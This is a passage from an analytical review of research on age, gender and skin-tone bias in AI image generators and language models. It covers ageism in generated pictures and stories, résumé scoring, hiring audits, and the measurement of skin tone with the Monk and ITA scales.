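Grey hair alone would be a poor guide to women's age, since many older women dye their hair, but the pictures also show wrinkles less often on women than on men. The DALL·E 3 figures for women are much less certain because the model drew only 39 women, just one of whom showed any sign of ageing. The true share could be as high as about 13%, which would still be well below the men's 22%.

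Some of the age gap between women and men may come from the jobs they were shown in. Ideogram drew women mostly in occupations where women are the majority, and it might draw both sexes younger in those occupations. Comparing women and men in the same job would separate the effect of gender from that of occupation, but the study gives only examples of this comparison. For the prompt "physicist", Ideogram drew one smooth-skinned young woman and three men with wrinkles and greying hair.

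Seniority had a larger effect than sex. For 11 of the occupations, the researchers added "professor" or "student" to the prompt. Ideogram gave wrinkles to 88% of the professors and none of the students. Men made up 70% of its professors and 45% of its students. DALL·E 3 gave 77% of its professors grey hair. Both generators could easily draw older people when a title implied long experience.

Image generators can also draw more older people when a prompt describes someone negatively. Porikli and Porikli compared prompts containing positive words, such as "smart" and "successful", with prompts containing negative ones, such as "ignorant" and "poor". In Flux-1's pictures, seniors made up 24% of the people for the positive words and 47% for the negative ones. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the shares were 13% and 23%. Flux-1 also drew more seniors in high-income jobs than in low-income ones, so it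 linked old age with both high status and bad qualities. An audit that only counted older people would not distinguish the flattering results from the unflattering ones.

Viewers may judge such pictures differently depending on whether they think AI or a human made them. In an experiment with 495 people, Messingschlager and Appel found that pictures of older people provoked more moral outrage when participants thought AI had made them. Participants saw less bias in pictures of college students when they thought AI was responsible.

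### Errors in estimating age

Software that estimates age makes errors of several years even with photographs of real people whose ages are on record. In 2014, NIST, the US standards agency, found that the most accurate program was wrong by 4.3 years on average and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. By October 2024, the leading program's average error was about 2.75 years on photographs from applications and border crossings, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gave the first results of NIST's current test, which covered six programs, and Hanaoka told NIST there was "a wide range in performance" among them.

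Errors of this size matter most near the edge of an age band. If a program is off by 2.75 years on average, and its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, it would estimate that a 63-year-old was 65 or older about 28% of the time. But it would almost never mistake a 60-year-old for a 30-year-old. The large surplus of people aged 25–34 in Midjourney's pictures is therefore probably real, while the 5% share for people aged 65–79 is less certain.

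Averaging removes most random error, but not errors that consistently run in one direction. Generated faces may cause such errors because they can combine signs of different ages. DALL·E 3, for example, often drew men with grey hair and smooth skin. LLaVA may also make larger errors than the specialised programs that NIST tests.

Small faces are another likely source of error. NIST now reports how accuracy varies with the number of pixels between the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. In the Midjourney study's examples of housework, "a person" usually appeared at a distance and often from behind, while "an older person" appeared in close-up. The software may therefore have had better evidence of age in the pictures of "an older person".

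Many researchers use a few wide age bands instead of exact ages. *FairImagen* (2025), a method for reducing bias in generators, uses three because it is hard to tell a generated 35-year-old from a 38-year-old: young (about 18–30), middle-aged (31–55) and elderly (56 or over). Wide bands reduce labelling errors but can hide a lack of very old people, as can the cut-off of 39 that some fine-tuning studies use for "old".

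### How generators portray older people

*Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* (Martens, Virgin and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of 164 pictures that DALL·E 2 made from the same 31 prompts about old age and its illnesses, the first in October and November 2022 and the second in September 2023. Ten raters, most of them medical students, judged the 300 pictures in which they could recognise a facial expression.

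White people appeared about five times as often as people of other races in both years. The average number of Asian people that raters counted rose from 20 to 31, and the number from other groups rose from 6 to 14. The balance of emotions didn't change. Martens and colleagues found no significant difference between the numbers of negative, positive and neutral expressions in either year, although they say in their discussion that negative expressions outnumbered positive and neutral ones.

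The study can't show that DALL·E 2 made older people look frail when the prompt didn't call for it. Some prompts included "frail older adult" and "dementia", so frailty in those pictures would reflect the wording. The raters also recorded only sex, race, social class and emotion, not signs of frailty. A better test would use neutral prompts and compare the results with pictures from prompts that don't mention age.

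Osinga, Jintaganon and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on two newer generators, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6, in *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's*. They made 1,056 portraits, and four researchers judged the expressions without knowing which prompt or generator had produced them.

| Person in the prompt | DALL·E 3, positive | DALL·E 3, negative | Midjourney, negative |
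|---|---|---|---|
| No age or illness given | 12.4% | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| Older or elderly | 36.9% | 4.7% | 12.8% |
| With dementia or Alzheimer's disease | 18.7% | 34.2% | 23.2% |

DALL·E 3 drew older people as happier than people whose age the prompt didn't specify. Midjourney drew too few happy faces overall for a similar comparison, and its small increase in negative expressions for older people could be due to chance. Both generators drew many more unhappy faces when the prompt mentioned dementia, which suggests that the DALL·E 2 pictures may have been gloomy partly because of prompts about illness. The paper's methods and results sections give different numbers of portraits per group, so small differences between groups are weak evidence.

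None of the 1,056 portraits showed a walking stick, hearing aid or other assistive device. Most were headshots, which would hide a stick or walking frame but not always a hearing aid. DALL·E 3 showed older people sitting in 88 portraits, compared with 8 for people of unspecified age. Its cheerful portraits of older people could also reflect a stereotype. Osinga and colleagues warn that seeing older people as always wise and resilient can lead others to neglect their mental health.

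It isn't clear whether Midjourney 6.1 made older people look less happy, because two programs seem to give conflicting results for the same faces. LLaVA detected positive expressions in 46% of the pictures of "a person" and 25% of those of "an older person", and negative ones in 1% of each. But Linares-Lanzman and colleagues also used Midjourney to describe its own pictures, and the word "smiling" appeared 134 times in the descriptions of older people and 76 times in the others.

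The differences in sex and race were larger. Men made up 48% of the people when the prompt gave no age and 67% when it included "older", although women are the majority of the world's population aged 65 and over. The white share rose from 30% to 51%, and the Black share fell from 9% to zero. Software labels race unreliably, but at least a few older Black people should have appeared in 728 pictures.

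Clothing and lighting also changed. Midjourney's descriptions mentioned glasses 272 times for older people and 123 times for the others, sweaters 130 times compared with 46, and hairstyles 5 times compared with 65. Glasses are a realistic detail, since eyesight often worsens with age, but it is harder to justify how rarely the descriptions mentioned older people's hairstyles.

Pictures of older people were about 11% darker. In *Art, aging, and artificial intelligence*, Allen, Xu and colleagues (2024) also found that Midjourney's pictures of older people were darker, using 465 pictures and prompts about social exclusion. Linares-Lanzman and colleagues interpret the darkness as a negative signal, but the pictures could be darker because more of the scenes were indoors.

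None of these studies covers the image models that OpenAI released in 2026. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) describes exaggerated wrinkles and harsh lighting in pictures of elderly people, but its handful of examples is too small to show how common the problem is.

### Objects for older people

Stereotypes about age can affect pictures that contain no people. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and SDXL with prompts for cars, laptops, backpacks, cups and teddy bears. Some prompts named only the object, and others added a group of users, such as "for elderly". The researchers generated 20 pictures for each combination of model and prompt, 2,700 in all, and used GPT-4o to label features such as colour and shape. A human checker agreed with about 95% of the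 labels in a sample.

All 20 cups that GPT Image-1 designed for elderly people were sippy cups, the lidded kind that toddlers use. The laptops it designed for them tended to be plastic instead of metal, with screens that looked like educational software. Imagen 4 left at least one door off every car it designed for elderly people. A missing door doesn't match any obvious stereotype, so it may be a drawing error that the prompt's wording happened to trigger.

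For each feature, Choi and colleagues compared the mix of results from the plain prompt, P, with the mix from a prompt that named a group, Q. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

M is the average of P and Q. The score is zero when the mixes are identical and highest when they have nothing in common, as when every plain cup has an open top and every cup for elderly people has a lid. Averaging the researchers' scores across the five objects gives these results:

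| Generator | For young adults | For middle-aged people | For elderly people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image-1 | 0.298 | 0.231 | 0.419 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.358 |
| SDXL | 0.214 | 0.199 | 0.205 |

Only GPT Image-1 changed its designs much more for elderly people than for young adults. With just 20 pictures in each group, chance pushes every score above zero. Choi and colleagues conclude that plain prompts favour middle-aged users, because the scores for that group were lowest on average. Another possibility is that the phrase "for middle-aged people" has little effect on a generator, since companies seldom describe a cup or a laptop that way.

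When asked for a cup for an elderly person, GPT Image-1 produced a toddler's cup every time. Some change in design is reasonable, since the user may want something easy to hold, but most older people drink from ordinary cups.

### Children and adultification

Generators can also get children's ages wrong. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation* reports that a boy requested as three years old and a girl requested as 11 both looked older, and that the girl looked 14 to 16 in one picture. The evidence is again a few examples.

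A larger study looked for adultification, the tendency to see Black girls as older and more mature than white girls of the same age. Earlier research had found this bias in people, and linked it to harsher treatment in schools and by the police. Between November 2024 and April 2025, Castleman and Korolova asked four image generators for Black and white girls aged 10, 14 and 18, each wearing a dress. They made 360 pictures with each generator and recruited 192 American raters, balanced by sex and broad racial group, to estimate the girls' ages. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025), they report how many years older the Black girls looked on average. A negative number means that they looked younger:

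| Age in the prompt | Meta | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Playground 2.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 14 | +1.2 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −2.7 |
| 18 | +2.2 | +2.5 | +3.5 | −0.5 |

The evidence that generators make Black girls look older than white girls is strongest at 18, where the difference was statistically clear for every generator except FLUX. At 10 and 14, the only result showing Black girls as older at the 5% significance level was Meta's at 14. Stable Diffusion's Black ten-year-olds looked clearly younger than its white ones. Raters also judged the Black girls' dresses more revealing in Meta's and Playground's pictures, but not in FLUX's or Stable Diffusion's.

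The prompts included adjectives about the girls' looks, one of them sexual, so the results may not apply to ordinary requests, such as a picture of a girl in class. The raters may also have overestimated the Black girls' ages, as people tend to do with Black children. That can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the raters gave Stable Diffusion's Black ten-year-olds lower ages.

Castleman and Korolova found related behaviour in language models. They asked models to invent profiles of two misbehaving girls, whose names suggested their race, and to assign each girl either detention or suspension. GPT-4o chose suspension 16 percentage points more often for Black girls than for white girls, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 14 points more often. GPT-3.5 showed no clear difference. When the researchers asked directly for ratings on traits such as "mature" and "defiant", GPT-4o rated Black girls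 lower than white girls, so a test using only direct questions would have missed its harsher punishment of Black girls.

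## Age in generated text

Language models give people ages in text through birth dates, career stages and mentions of grandchildren. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), published in *Nature*, is the largest study of this kind. It tests for one stereotype, that women are younger than men, in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, in nine language models, and in résumés that ChatGPT wrote and scored.

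### Women's and men's ages online

Most of the images that people rated for age came from Google. In August 2020 the researchers searched for thousands of English words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and kept the first 100 pictures for each. They repeated most of the searches with "female" and "male" added, which brought the total to 657,035 pictures with faces. Three paid coders judged the sex and age band of each face. In the searches without those added words, women were on average 0.37 of an age band younger than men, and on Wikipedia the gap was 0.71 of a band. The bands were 6 to 20 years wide, so these gaps don't convert directly into years.

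Coders might underestimate women's ages, so the researchers also used dated photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on the film site IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google's results and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. These are real age differences, and they probably reflect whom the entertainment business hires and promotes. They would mislead a model only if it applied the same pattern to people in other jobs, such as accountants or nurses.

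American workers show no similar gap. In 2023 the share of women in an occupation had almost no correlation with the occupation's median age (r = −0.05). The comparison with Google's pictures is coarse, because the official figures list women's and men's ages separately only for five broad industries. But in sales, services and production, women were older than men in every year the researchers checked, while Google's pictures showed the men as older.

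The study describes the age gap as starkest in occupations with high status and pay, but the correlations behind this are weak (0.08 with perceived status and 0.11 with earnings). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation between occupations.

The researchers then looked for the stereotype in text. Like CLIP, language models place words and sentences with similar meanings close together. For each of 3,495 social roles, they measured whether a model placed it nearer to sentences about males or females, and nearer to sentences about older or younger people. In GPT-2 Large, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019, the roles placed nearer to males also tended to be nearer to older people, with a correlation of 0.87. "Intern" and "secretary" were among the young, female roles, and "chairman of the board" was among the old, male ones. Eight other models, ranging from Word2Vec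 to GPT-4, showed the same pattern.

That correlation is very strong, but it concerns roles, not individual people. Interns are usually young whatever their sex, so the result can't predict how old a model will make a particular woman.

### The search experiment

The researchers also tested whether online pictures affect what people believe. In November 2023 they recruited a nationally representative American sample, and 459 people finished the task. Each person considered 22 of 54 occupations. One group searched Google Images for each occupation, uploaded a picture and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before estimating ages.

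People who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 5.46 years younger than those who had uploaded a picture of a man. Comparison with the control group suggests a smaller effect, with guesses 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man, a gap of about 2.4 years. Participants also chose their own pictures, so someone who already thought of dancers as young women may have picked a picture to match.

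A further analysis accounted for people's existing beliefs. Control participants guessed ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought women usually did. Among people who had searched for pictures of the jobs, the age gap between female and male was 0.84 years wider, which is probably the best estimate of what the search itself added.

In the same experiment, control participants gave a higher ideal age for recruits in jobs they associated more strongly with men (r = 0.58 across the 54 occupations). These participants hadn't searched for pictures of jobs, so the result shows an existing stereotype rather than an effect of Google's pictures.

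### Résumés that ChatGPT wrote and scored

According to the paper, the researchers ran the résumé test in June 2024 with GPT-4o mini. They paired the same 54 occupations with 16 female and 16 male names, chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The model wrote 20 résumés for each combination, or 34,560 in all, and each had to include a birth date, a graduation date and years of relevant experience.

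Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger on average, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience. When the prompt gave no name and left the applicant's sex to the model, the men were still 1.3 years older than the women in the same occupation, so the names can't be the whole explanation.

GPT-4o mini then scored 39,560 résumés from 1 to 100 for quality and fit with the job. Older applicants tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.27, so age accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. Age also helped men more than women, but the difference was only 0.04 points per year:

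0.04 × 30 years = 1.2 points

Between the ages of 30 and 60, a man's score would rise by 1.2 points more than a woman's. Young women scored higher than young men, so the model didn't favour men at every age. With occupation and name held constant, each year of age added about 0.04 points on average, so making women 1.6 years younger would lower their scores by less than a tenth of a point.

Small gaps can still matter if an employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, especially since most scores in the paper's chart fall between 85 and 100. But it isn't clear that age itself raised the scores, because older applicants usually had longer careers and the analysis didn't hold experience constant. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, Guilbeault thinks the findings could help explain why the glass ceiling persists. The scoring gap seems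 too small to explain much of its persistence.

In the résumé test, the researchers changed only the name in the prompt, so the name must have caused the difference in ages. The test doesn't show where GPT-4o mini learned the pattern. The model's training text, its tuning or both could be responsible, and Guilbeault and colleagues leave the mechanism to future research. They suggest that part of the problem may be that men write most of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia, two common sources of training text.

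The paper also says that ChatGPT amplifies the bias. This is true relative to the American workforce, where women and men have similar ages, but unproven relative to the training data. The 1.6-year gap in the résumés is smaller than any of the three gaps in the celebrity photographs, so the model may have weakened a skew it learned from the web.

### Age and hiring in newer models

In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to most large American companies, must face claims that it discriminated against older workers, women and Black applicants. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which reports the ruling, audits 14 language models for bias by race and gender, but not age.

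Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, did ask newer models about age. They presented ten models with the statement "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers", and with the same statement after swapping "younger" and "older". Each model gave 720 answers across 12 languages. The scale runs from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, and the last column is half the difference between the two scores:

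| Model | Younger workers benefit organizations more | Older workers benefit organizations more | Lean towards older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.92 | −0.43 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.82 | −0.57 | 0.12 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | −0.07 |

Nine of the ten models leaned towards older workers, most of them weakly. The paper describes this as a mild endorsement of older workers, but its scoring reverses the sign of answers to the second statement. The table restores the original signs. Eight models disagreed with both statements on average, Gemini was close to neutral on the second, and only Llama agreed that older workers were better for an organization.

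Most models' answers reject both generalisations, which is reassuring, but those answers did not involve an applicant. A model can answer that younger workers are not better and still give an older applicant a lower score. Castleman and Korolova found a similar mismatch between GPT-4o's direct ratings of Black girls and the punishments it selected for them.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) comes closer to real hiring because it gives models a vacancy and an applicant's profile altered to signal age, race and sex. It compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the same models after post-training, which includes preference tuning. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, post-training shifted the measure of age bias by −0.075, which probably means slightly lower ratings for older applicants.

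Even a shift that small can matter because post-trained models tend to share their biases, so every employer's model may reject the same applicant, which the paper calls systemic exclusion. The rate of systemic exclusion ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% across applicant profiles with base models and from 47% to 55% with post-trained ones, and the differences between profiles followed age. Most of the increase affected every group, so age bias can explain only the gap of up to eight percentage points between them. Still, the comparison supports the view that post-training can add an age skew that base models mostly lack.

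### Who appears in everyday stories

Sojib and colleagues collected 594 stories from Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama. The stories show which ages a model chooses on its own, unlike hiring tests, which usually state or signal an applicant's age. Each prompt asked for a 500-word story about a subject such as online banking or making friends, "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" or "for a person". Each model answered every prompt three times.

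The median age in the neutral stories was 30, much closer to the median in stories for younger adults (23) than in those for older adults (72). Only 6% of protagonists in the neutral stories were aged 40 to 59, although roughly three in ten of the world's adults are in that age group. Midjourney's pictures of "a person" also underrepresented middle-aged people. The few protagonists aged 60 or over all came from Gemini. Median ages varied by subject, from 26 for employment and career growth to 38 for new technology.

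The researchers checked this result with a measure that doesn't require anyone to estimate an age. A text-embedding model turned each story into a list of numbers, and they calculated

lean = cos(n, y) − cos(n, o)

Here n is a story with no stated age, y is the average of the same model's stories for younger adults on that subject, and o is the average of its stories for older adults. The cosine is higher when two lists are more alike. If a neutral story about debt has a cosine of 0.90 with y and 0.85 with o, its lean is +0.05, so it reads more like a story for a younger adult.

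The average lean was +0.043, and it was positive for 21 of the 22 subjects, all but current politics. The measure gives good evidence of direction but not of size, because a lean of 0.043 doesn't correspond to any number of years. It also responds to everything in a story, not just age, so a story about a 50-year-old looking for a job may resemble the younger stories.

The researchers used another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to identify the protagonists' ages, without telling it which model or prompt had produced each story. Only 24% of the neutral stories stated the protagonist's age, so Claude estimated most ages from clues such as career stage and family. If Claude also tends to assume that an ordinary person is about 30, its estimates could create the pattern the researchers were looking for. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the median age was also 30 in the stories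 that stated one.

Claude's judgments about who helped whom are harder to check because no human coders repeated them. Claude was also told that the study was about age and asked to list age stereotypes in the same response, which may have made it more likely to identify help from younger people. In stories for older adults, younger characters helped the protagonist in 55% of cases and people of a similar age in only 8%. In stories for younger adults, someone older helped in 30%.

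Older protagonists solved the main problem themselves in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger protagonists. This difference wasn't statistically significant. It would narrowly have been if all the stories had been independent, but three answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, and the researchers allowed for that. The average also hides a difference between models:

| Model | Younger protagonist solves the problem | Older protagonist solves the problem | Younger character helps older protagonist |
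|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 47% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 33% | 50% |

Llama, the oldest of the three models, accounts for nearly all of the gap in problem-solving. GPT-5 has no such gap, but it shows the most help from younger characters. None of its older protagonists got help from someone their own age.

The wording of the prompts may have affected these results. A story "for an older adult" could mean a story for an older reader, and a model might then include a helpful grandchild to appeal to that reader. "Older" also seems to have suggested retirement, since most protagonists were at least 70.

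### Benevolent ageism

Few of these stories insult older people, and many end happily. In one, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." Her affection is obvious, but she makes the decision for him. This is benevolent ageism, which psychologists measure separately from hostile ageism because a person can show a lot of one and little of the other.

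Chen and others (2025) found that models answering the same kinds of questions as people showed less hostile ageism than humans but about as much of the benevolent kind. Three of the same researchers, Zhang, Ren and Song, had already described this pattern in six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, in *AGE-RELATED VALUE ORIENTATIONS IN LARGE LANGUAGE MODELS (LLMS)* (2024). Tuning that discourages offensive answers might explain it, since a patronising answer can sound kind, but the comparison didn't test this.

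The usual automated measures are also likely to miss benevolent ageism. Sentiment analysis scores how positive or negative a text's wording is, and toxicity filters detect abuse. One of Llama's stories includes the sentence "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change." A sentiment program would probably rate it as positive because of "eager". The stereotype is in "despite", which implies that eagerness is surprising in an older woman.

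A better measure scores warmth and competence separately. In studies, people typically stereotype older adults as warm but incompetent, a combination that invites pity. Hong and Choi (2025), in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model*, looked for this stereotype in GPT-4o's answers. In February 2025, they asked the model to describe the personality of a person aged 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and collected 100 answers for each age. They trained a scoring program on sentences such as "These people are always" followed by an adjective, and used it to rate each sentence in the answers from −1 to 1 on both qualities.

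Competence was highest at age 30, at 0.40, and fell steadily from 60. Warmth peaked at 40 and declined only slightly after that. The language was mostly positive at all ages, so measuring sentiment alone could easily have missed the fall in competence. Descriptions of people aged 70, 80 and 90 were much more alike than those of people in their thirties, forties and fifties.

Some stereotyping is almost inevitable because the prompt requires a generalisation about an age. The fall in competence may also be limited to some traits. GPT-4o often called older people wise and resilient, but it seldom used words for assertiveness and described them as having less ambition and drive. *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes* (Hong and Choi, 2026) compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek's chat model and found that both models consistently described older adults as having fewer ambitions and goals.

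Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that six models rated older people as both warm and competent. They tested earlier models with a different method, and a model might rate older people as capable when asked directly but give them few ambitions when it writes freely. Sojib and colleagues could have tested this in stories, because Claude also rated each protagonist's warmth and competence, but their paper doesn't analyse those ratings.

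Some evidence suggests that benevolent ageism from a language model affects people. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 80 younger adults to discuss ageing with either a model or a person. Both presented prepared text that expressed benevolent ageism and described older people as highly competent. Participants' attitudes and willingness to help older people changed more when they had talked to the model. With so few participants, the size of that difference is very uncertain. The experiment also can't show which of the two ideas had the effect, because the text combined them.

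## Skin tone and appearance in generated pictures

How skin looks in a photograph depends on the camera and the light. Imaging bias is error that cameras, lighting, processing or colour measurement introduce unequally across skin tones. It can affect both the photographs that generators learn from and researchers' measurements of generated pictures.

### Film, cameras and light

Colour film had the same bias toward lighter skin for decades. Kodak sent photo labs reference pictures of a white woman, known as Shirley cards, and technicians adjusted their equipment until her skin looked right. Film and prints also hold detail over only a limited range of brightness. If two people sit side by side and one face reflects a quarter as much light as the other, a photographer who sets the exposure for the lighter face may lose much of the detail in the darker one.

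The communication scholar Lorna Roth, who studied the history of the cards, found that Kodak improved its film's handling of dark browns partly because makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained about how their products looked. In the 1990s the company issued cards showing women of several races. Digital cameras don't need the cards, but their software still sets how bright a face should be and which colours count as neutral. Google adjusted these settings for darker skin in its Pixel 6 phone in 2021, under the name Real Tone.

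Image generators are still trained on web pictures taken with older equipment. It is hard to say how much these pictures contribute to badly drawn dark skin, because dark-skinned people are also rarer in the training pictures. Better cameras can't remove the effect of lighting. In controlled experiments that Balestri cites, lighting, camera and background changed apparent skin tone by more than one step on the ten-step Monk scale.

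### Scales and formulas for skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale comes from dermatology and has six types, which describe how easily skin burns or tans in the sun. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, object that it relies on self-reports about mostly white skin and over-represents lighter tones. AI researchers adopted it anyway, including for the *Gender Shades* audit of face-analysis software. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed his ten-step scale to cover the world's skin tones better. It comes with 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied lighting for labellers to use as examples.

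Monk and Eyee (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, surveyed 2,214 people in the United States about the Fitzpatrick scale, the Monk scale and the 40-shade palette of the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty. Respondents, especially women and people with darker skin, considered the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two. They rated the Monk scale about as inclusive as the Fenty palette, although it has a quarter as many shades. The survey measured whether people felt represented, not whether anyone can apply the scales accurately, and Monk was testing his own scale.

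Skin-tone scales are difficult to apply accurately. When Maurya and colleagues had 60 people in Munich label photographs from the Monk collection, their answers were off by 1.46 steps on average, and even the most accurate person was off by 1.20.

Software can instead calculate skin tone from the colours of the pixels. Researchers usually convert the pixels to CIELAB, a colour system designed so that equal distances look about equally large to the eye. It uses three numbers: L* for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* for red against green, and b* for yellow against blue. The individual typology angle, which dates from 1991, combines lightness and yellowness:

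ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

A higher angle means lighter skin. Angles from 41° to 55° usually count as light, and those from 28° to 41° as intermediate. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45°, so it counts as light. If warm lighting raises b* to 20, the angle falls to 37°, and the same skin counts as intermediate.

Warm light has the opposite effect on dark skin. An L* of 40 and a b* of 15 give an angle of −34°, which is in the darkest category. When b* rises to 20, the angle becomes −27°, one category lighter. An audit that ignores lighting may therefore underestimate the difference between light and dark skin.

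Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, criticise the angle for suiting mainly white people's skin and for reducing skin colour to light against dark. They measure lightness directly and add a hue angle:

h* = arctan(b* / a*)

A higher hue angle means yellower skin, and a lower one means redder skin. Hue is included because people notice it too, and because earlier research found more discrimination against people with yellower skin.

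### An audit of 3,200 pictures

In Balestri's early-2026 audit of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, software classified nearly everyone in the pictures as white. When measuring skin tone, Balestri tried to remove the effects of lighting. He evened out the contrast and corrected the colours using the brightest pixels in the background. He then masked out eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, grouped the remaining pixels by colour and averaged the largest groups, so that glare and deep shadow counted for less.

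The colour correction works well if the brightest part of the background is white. With a cream wall or a sunset behind the person, it would make the skin look cooler than it should. Leaving it out would probably be worse, because Balestri found that warm lighting made uncorrected skin measure darker and hid part of the skew towards light skin.

| Prompt | OpenAI, women | OpenAI, mean Monk step | Google, women | Google, mean Monk step |
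|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 1% | 3.50 | 87% | 4.16 |
| "a person" | 36% | 3.52 | 99% | 5.14 |
| "an individual" | 8% | 3.85 | 90% | 4.46 |
| "someone" | 73% | 3.42 | 100% | 4.49 |

Averaged over the four prompts, the people in Google's pictures were about one step darker on the Monk scale than those in OpenAI's. About 15% of the people in Google's pictures fell in the darker half of the Fitzpatrick scale, compared with almost nobody in OpenAI's. Yet the software classified none of Google's 1,600 people as Black or Asian, compared with 38 of OpenAI's as Black and six as Asian. An audit of race alone would have missed the difference in skin tone, while measuring only average tone could have made Google's pictures seem more racially varied than they were.

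Make-up and lighting may explain part of the gap between the models. Balestri noticed that women in the pictures often wore blush or other warm-toned make-up on their cheeks, and his mask didn't exclude this make-up. Men wore less make-up and more often appeared in flat or cool light. Women's skin measured darker than men's overall, and Google's model generated far more pictures of women.

Make-up probably isn't the whole explanation, judging by the figures for each prompt. OpenAI's pictures of "someone" had the most women of its four sets and also the lightest skin. Google's pictures of "a person" and "someone" both showed almost only women, but their average tones differed by 0.65 steps. The comparison between women and men is also partly a comparison between companies, since about three-quarters of the women came from Google's model. Google's model may still use heavier make-up or warmer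 light than OpenAI's. Measuring only the forehead, where people seldom wear blush, would be a simple check on the effect of make-up.

### Skin tone and income

Even a generator that draws a full range of skin tones by default could show colorism by giving rich people lighter skin. To test this, Maurya and colleagues asked three generators for identity-card portraits of people in 210 occupations, each described as "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". They wrote two versions of every prompt, one that also asked for a neutral expression, a plain background and no make-up, and one that didn't. Each generator made one picture per prompt, and 2,515 of the 2,520 pictures were usable.

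The language model GPT-5 mini then assigned each face a step on the Monk skin tone scale. The researchers counted steps 1 to 5 as light. Across all three generators, 96.4% of the faces were light for high-income prompts and 69.4% for low-income prompts.

| Generator | Light faces, high income | Light faces, low income | Darker for low income by (Monk steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 97.9% | 59.7% | 1.61 |
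| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100% | 83.7% | 1.54 |
| Grok 2 Image | 91.4% | 65.0% | 0.79 |

The shift in steps is a better measure than the share of light faces, which depends heavily on the cut-off. OpenAI's and Google's models shifted by nearly the same amount, but the share of light faces fell by 38 percentage points for OpenAI's model and 16 for Google's. The drops differed because the low-income faces averaged 5.1 for OpenAI's model, right next to the cut-off, and 4.4 for Google's.

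The automated judge could also be wrong. On photographs of real people, GPT-5 mini was more accurate than the human labellers, but its error still averaged 0.93 steps, which is more than Grok's entire shift. Random errors largely cancel out over many pictures, however. If they have a standard deviation of about 1.2 steps, and each generator made about 420 pictures for each income level, the error in the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

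1.2 × √(2/420) ≈ 0.08 steps

That is about a tenth of Grok's shift and a twentieth of the other two.

More pictures don't reduce systematic error. If GPT-5 mini labelled every face one step too light, the difference between high and low income would stay the same, but an error that depends on income could distort it. GPT-5 mini might label the same skin darker when the person's clothes are worn, or it might have learned the same stereotype as the image generators. To explain the results for OpenAI's and Google's models, this error would have to exceed 1.5 steps, which seems too large for a model with an average error of 0.93. It could more easily explain much of Grok's shift. Maurya and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini only on photographs, so its error on generated faces is unknown. Having people label a sample of the portraits would help measure it.

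The stricter prompts reduced the shift only a little (from 1.65 to 1.43 steps for Google's model, for example), and chance could explain the reduction for all three generators. Scenery and make-up are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though clothing and lighting could still have differed.

Because every prompt mentioned high or low income, the study can't show whether mentioning wealth made faces lighter than usual or mentioning poverty made them darker. With Balestri's neutral prompts, the same Google model averaged about 4.6, close to its low-income average of 4.4 and well above its high-income average of 2.9. This suggests that mentioning wealth lightened the faces, but the two studies measured skin tone differently. Maurya and colleagues also write that the generators amplify stereotypes, but they didn't compare the portraits with training data or with the skin tones of real people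 at each income level.

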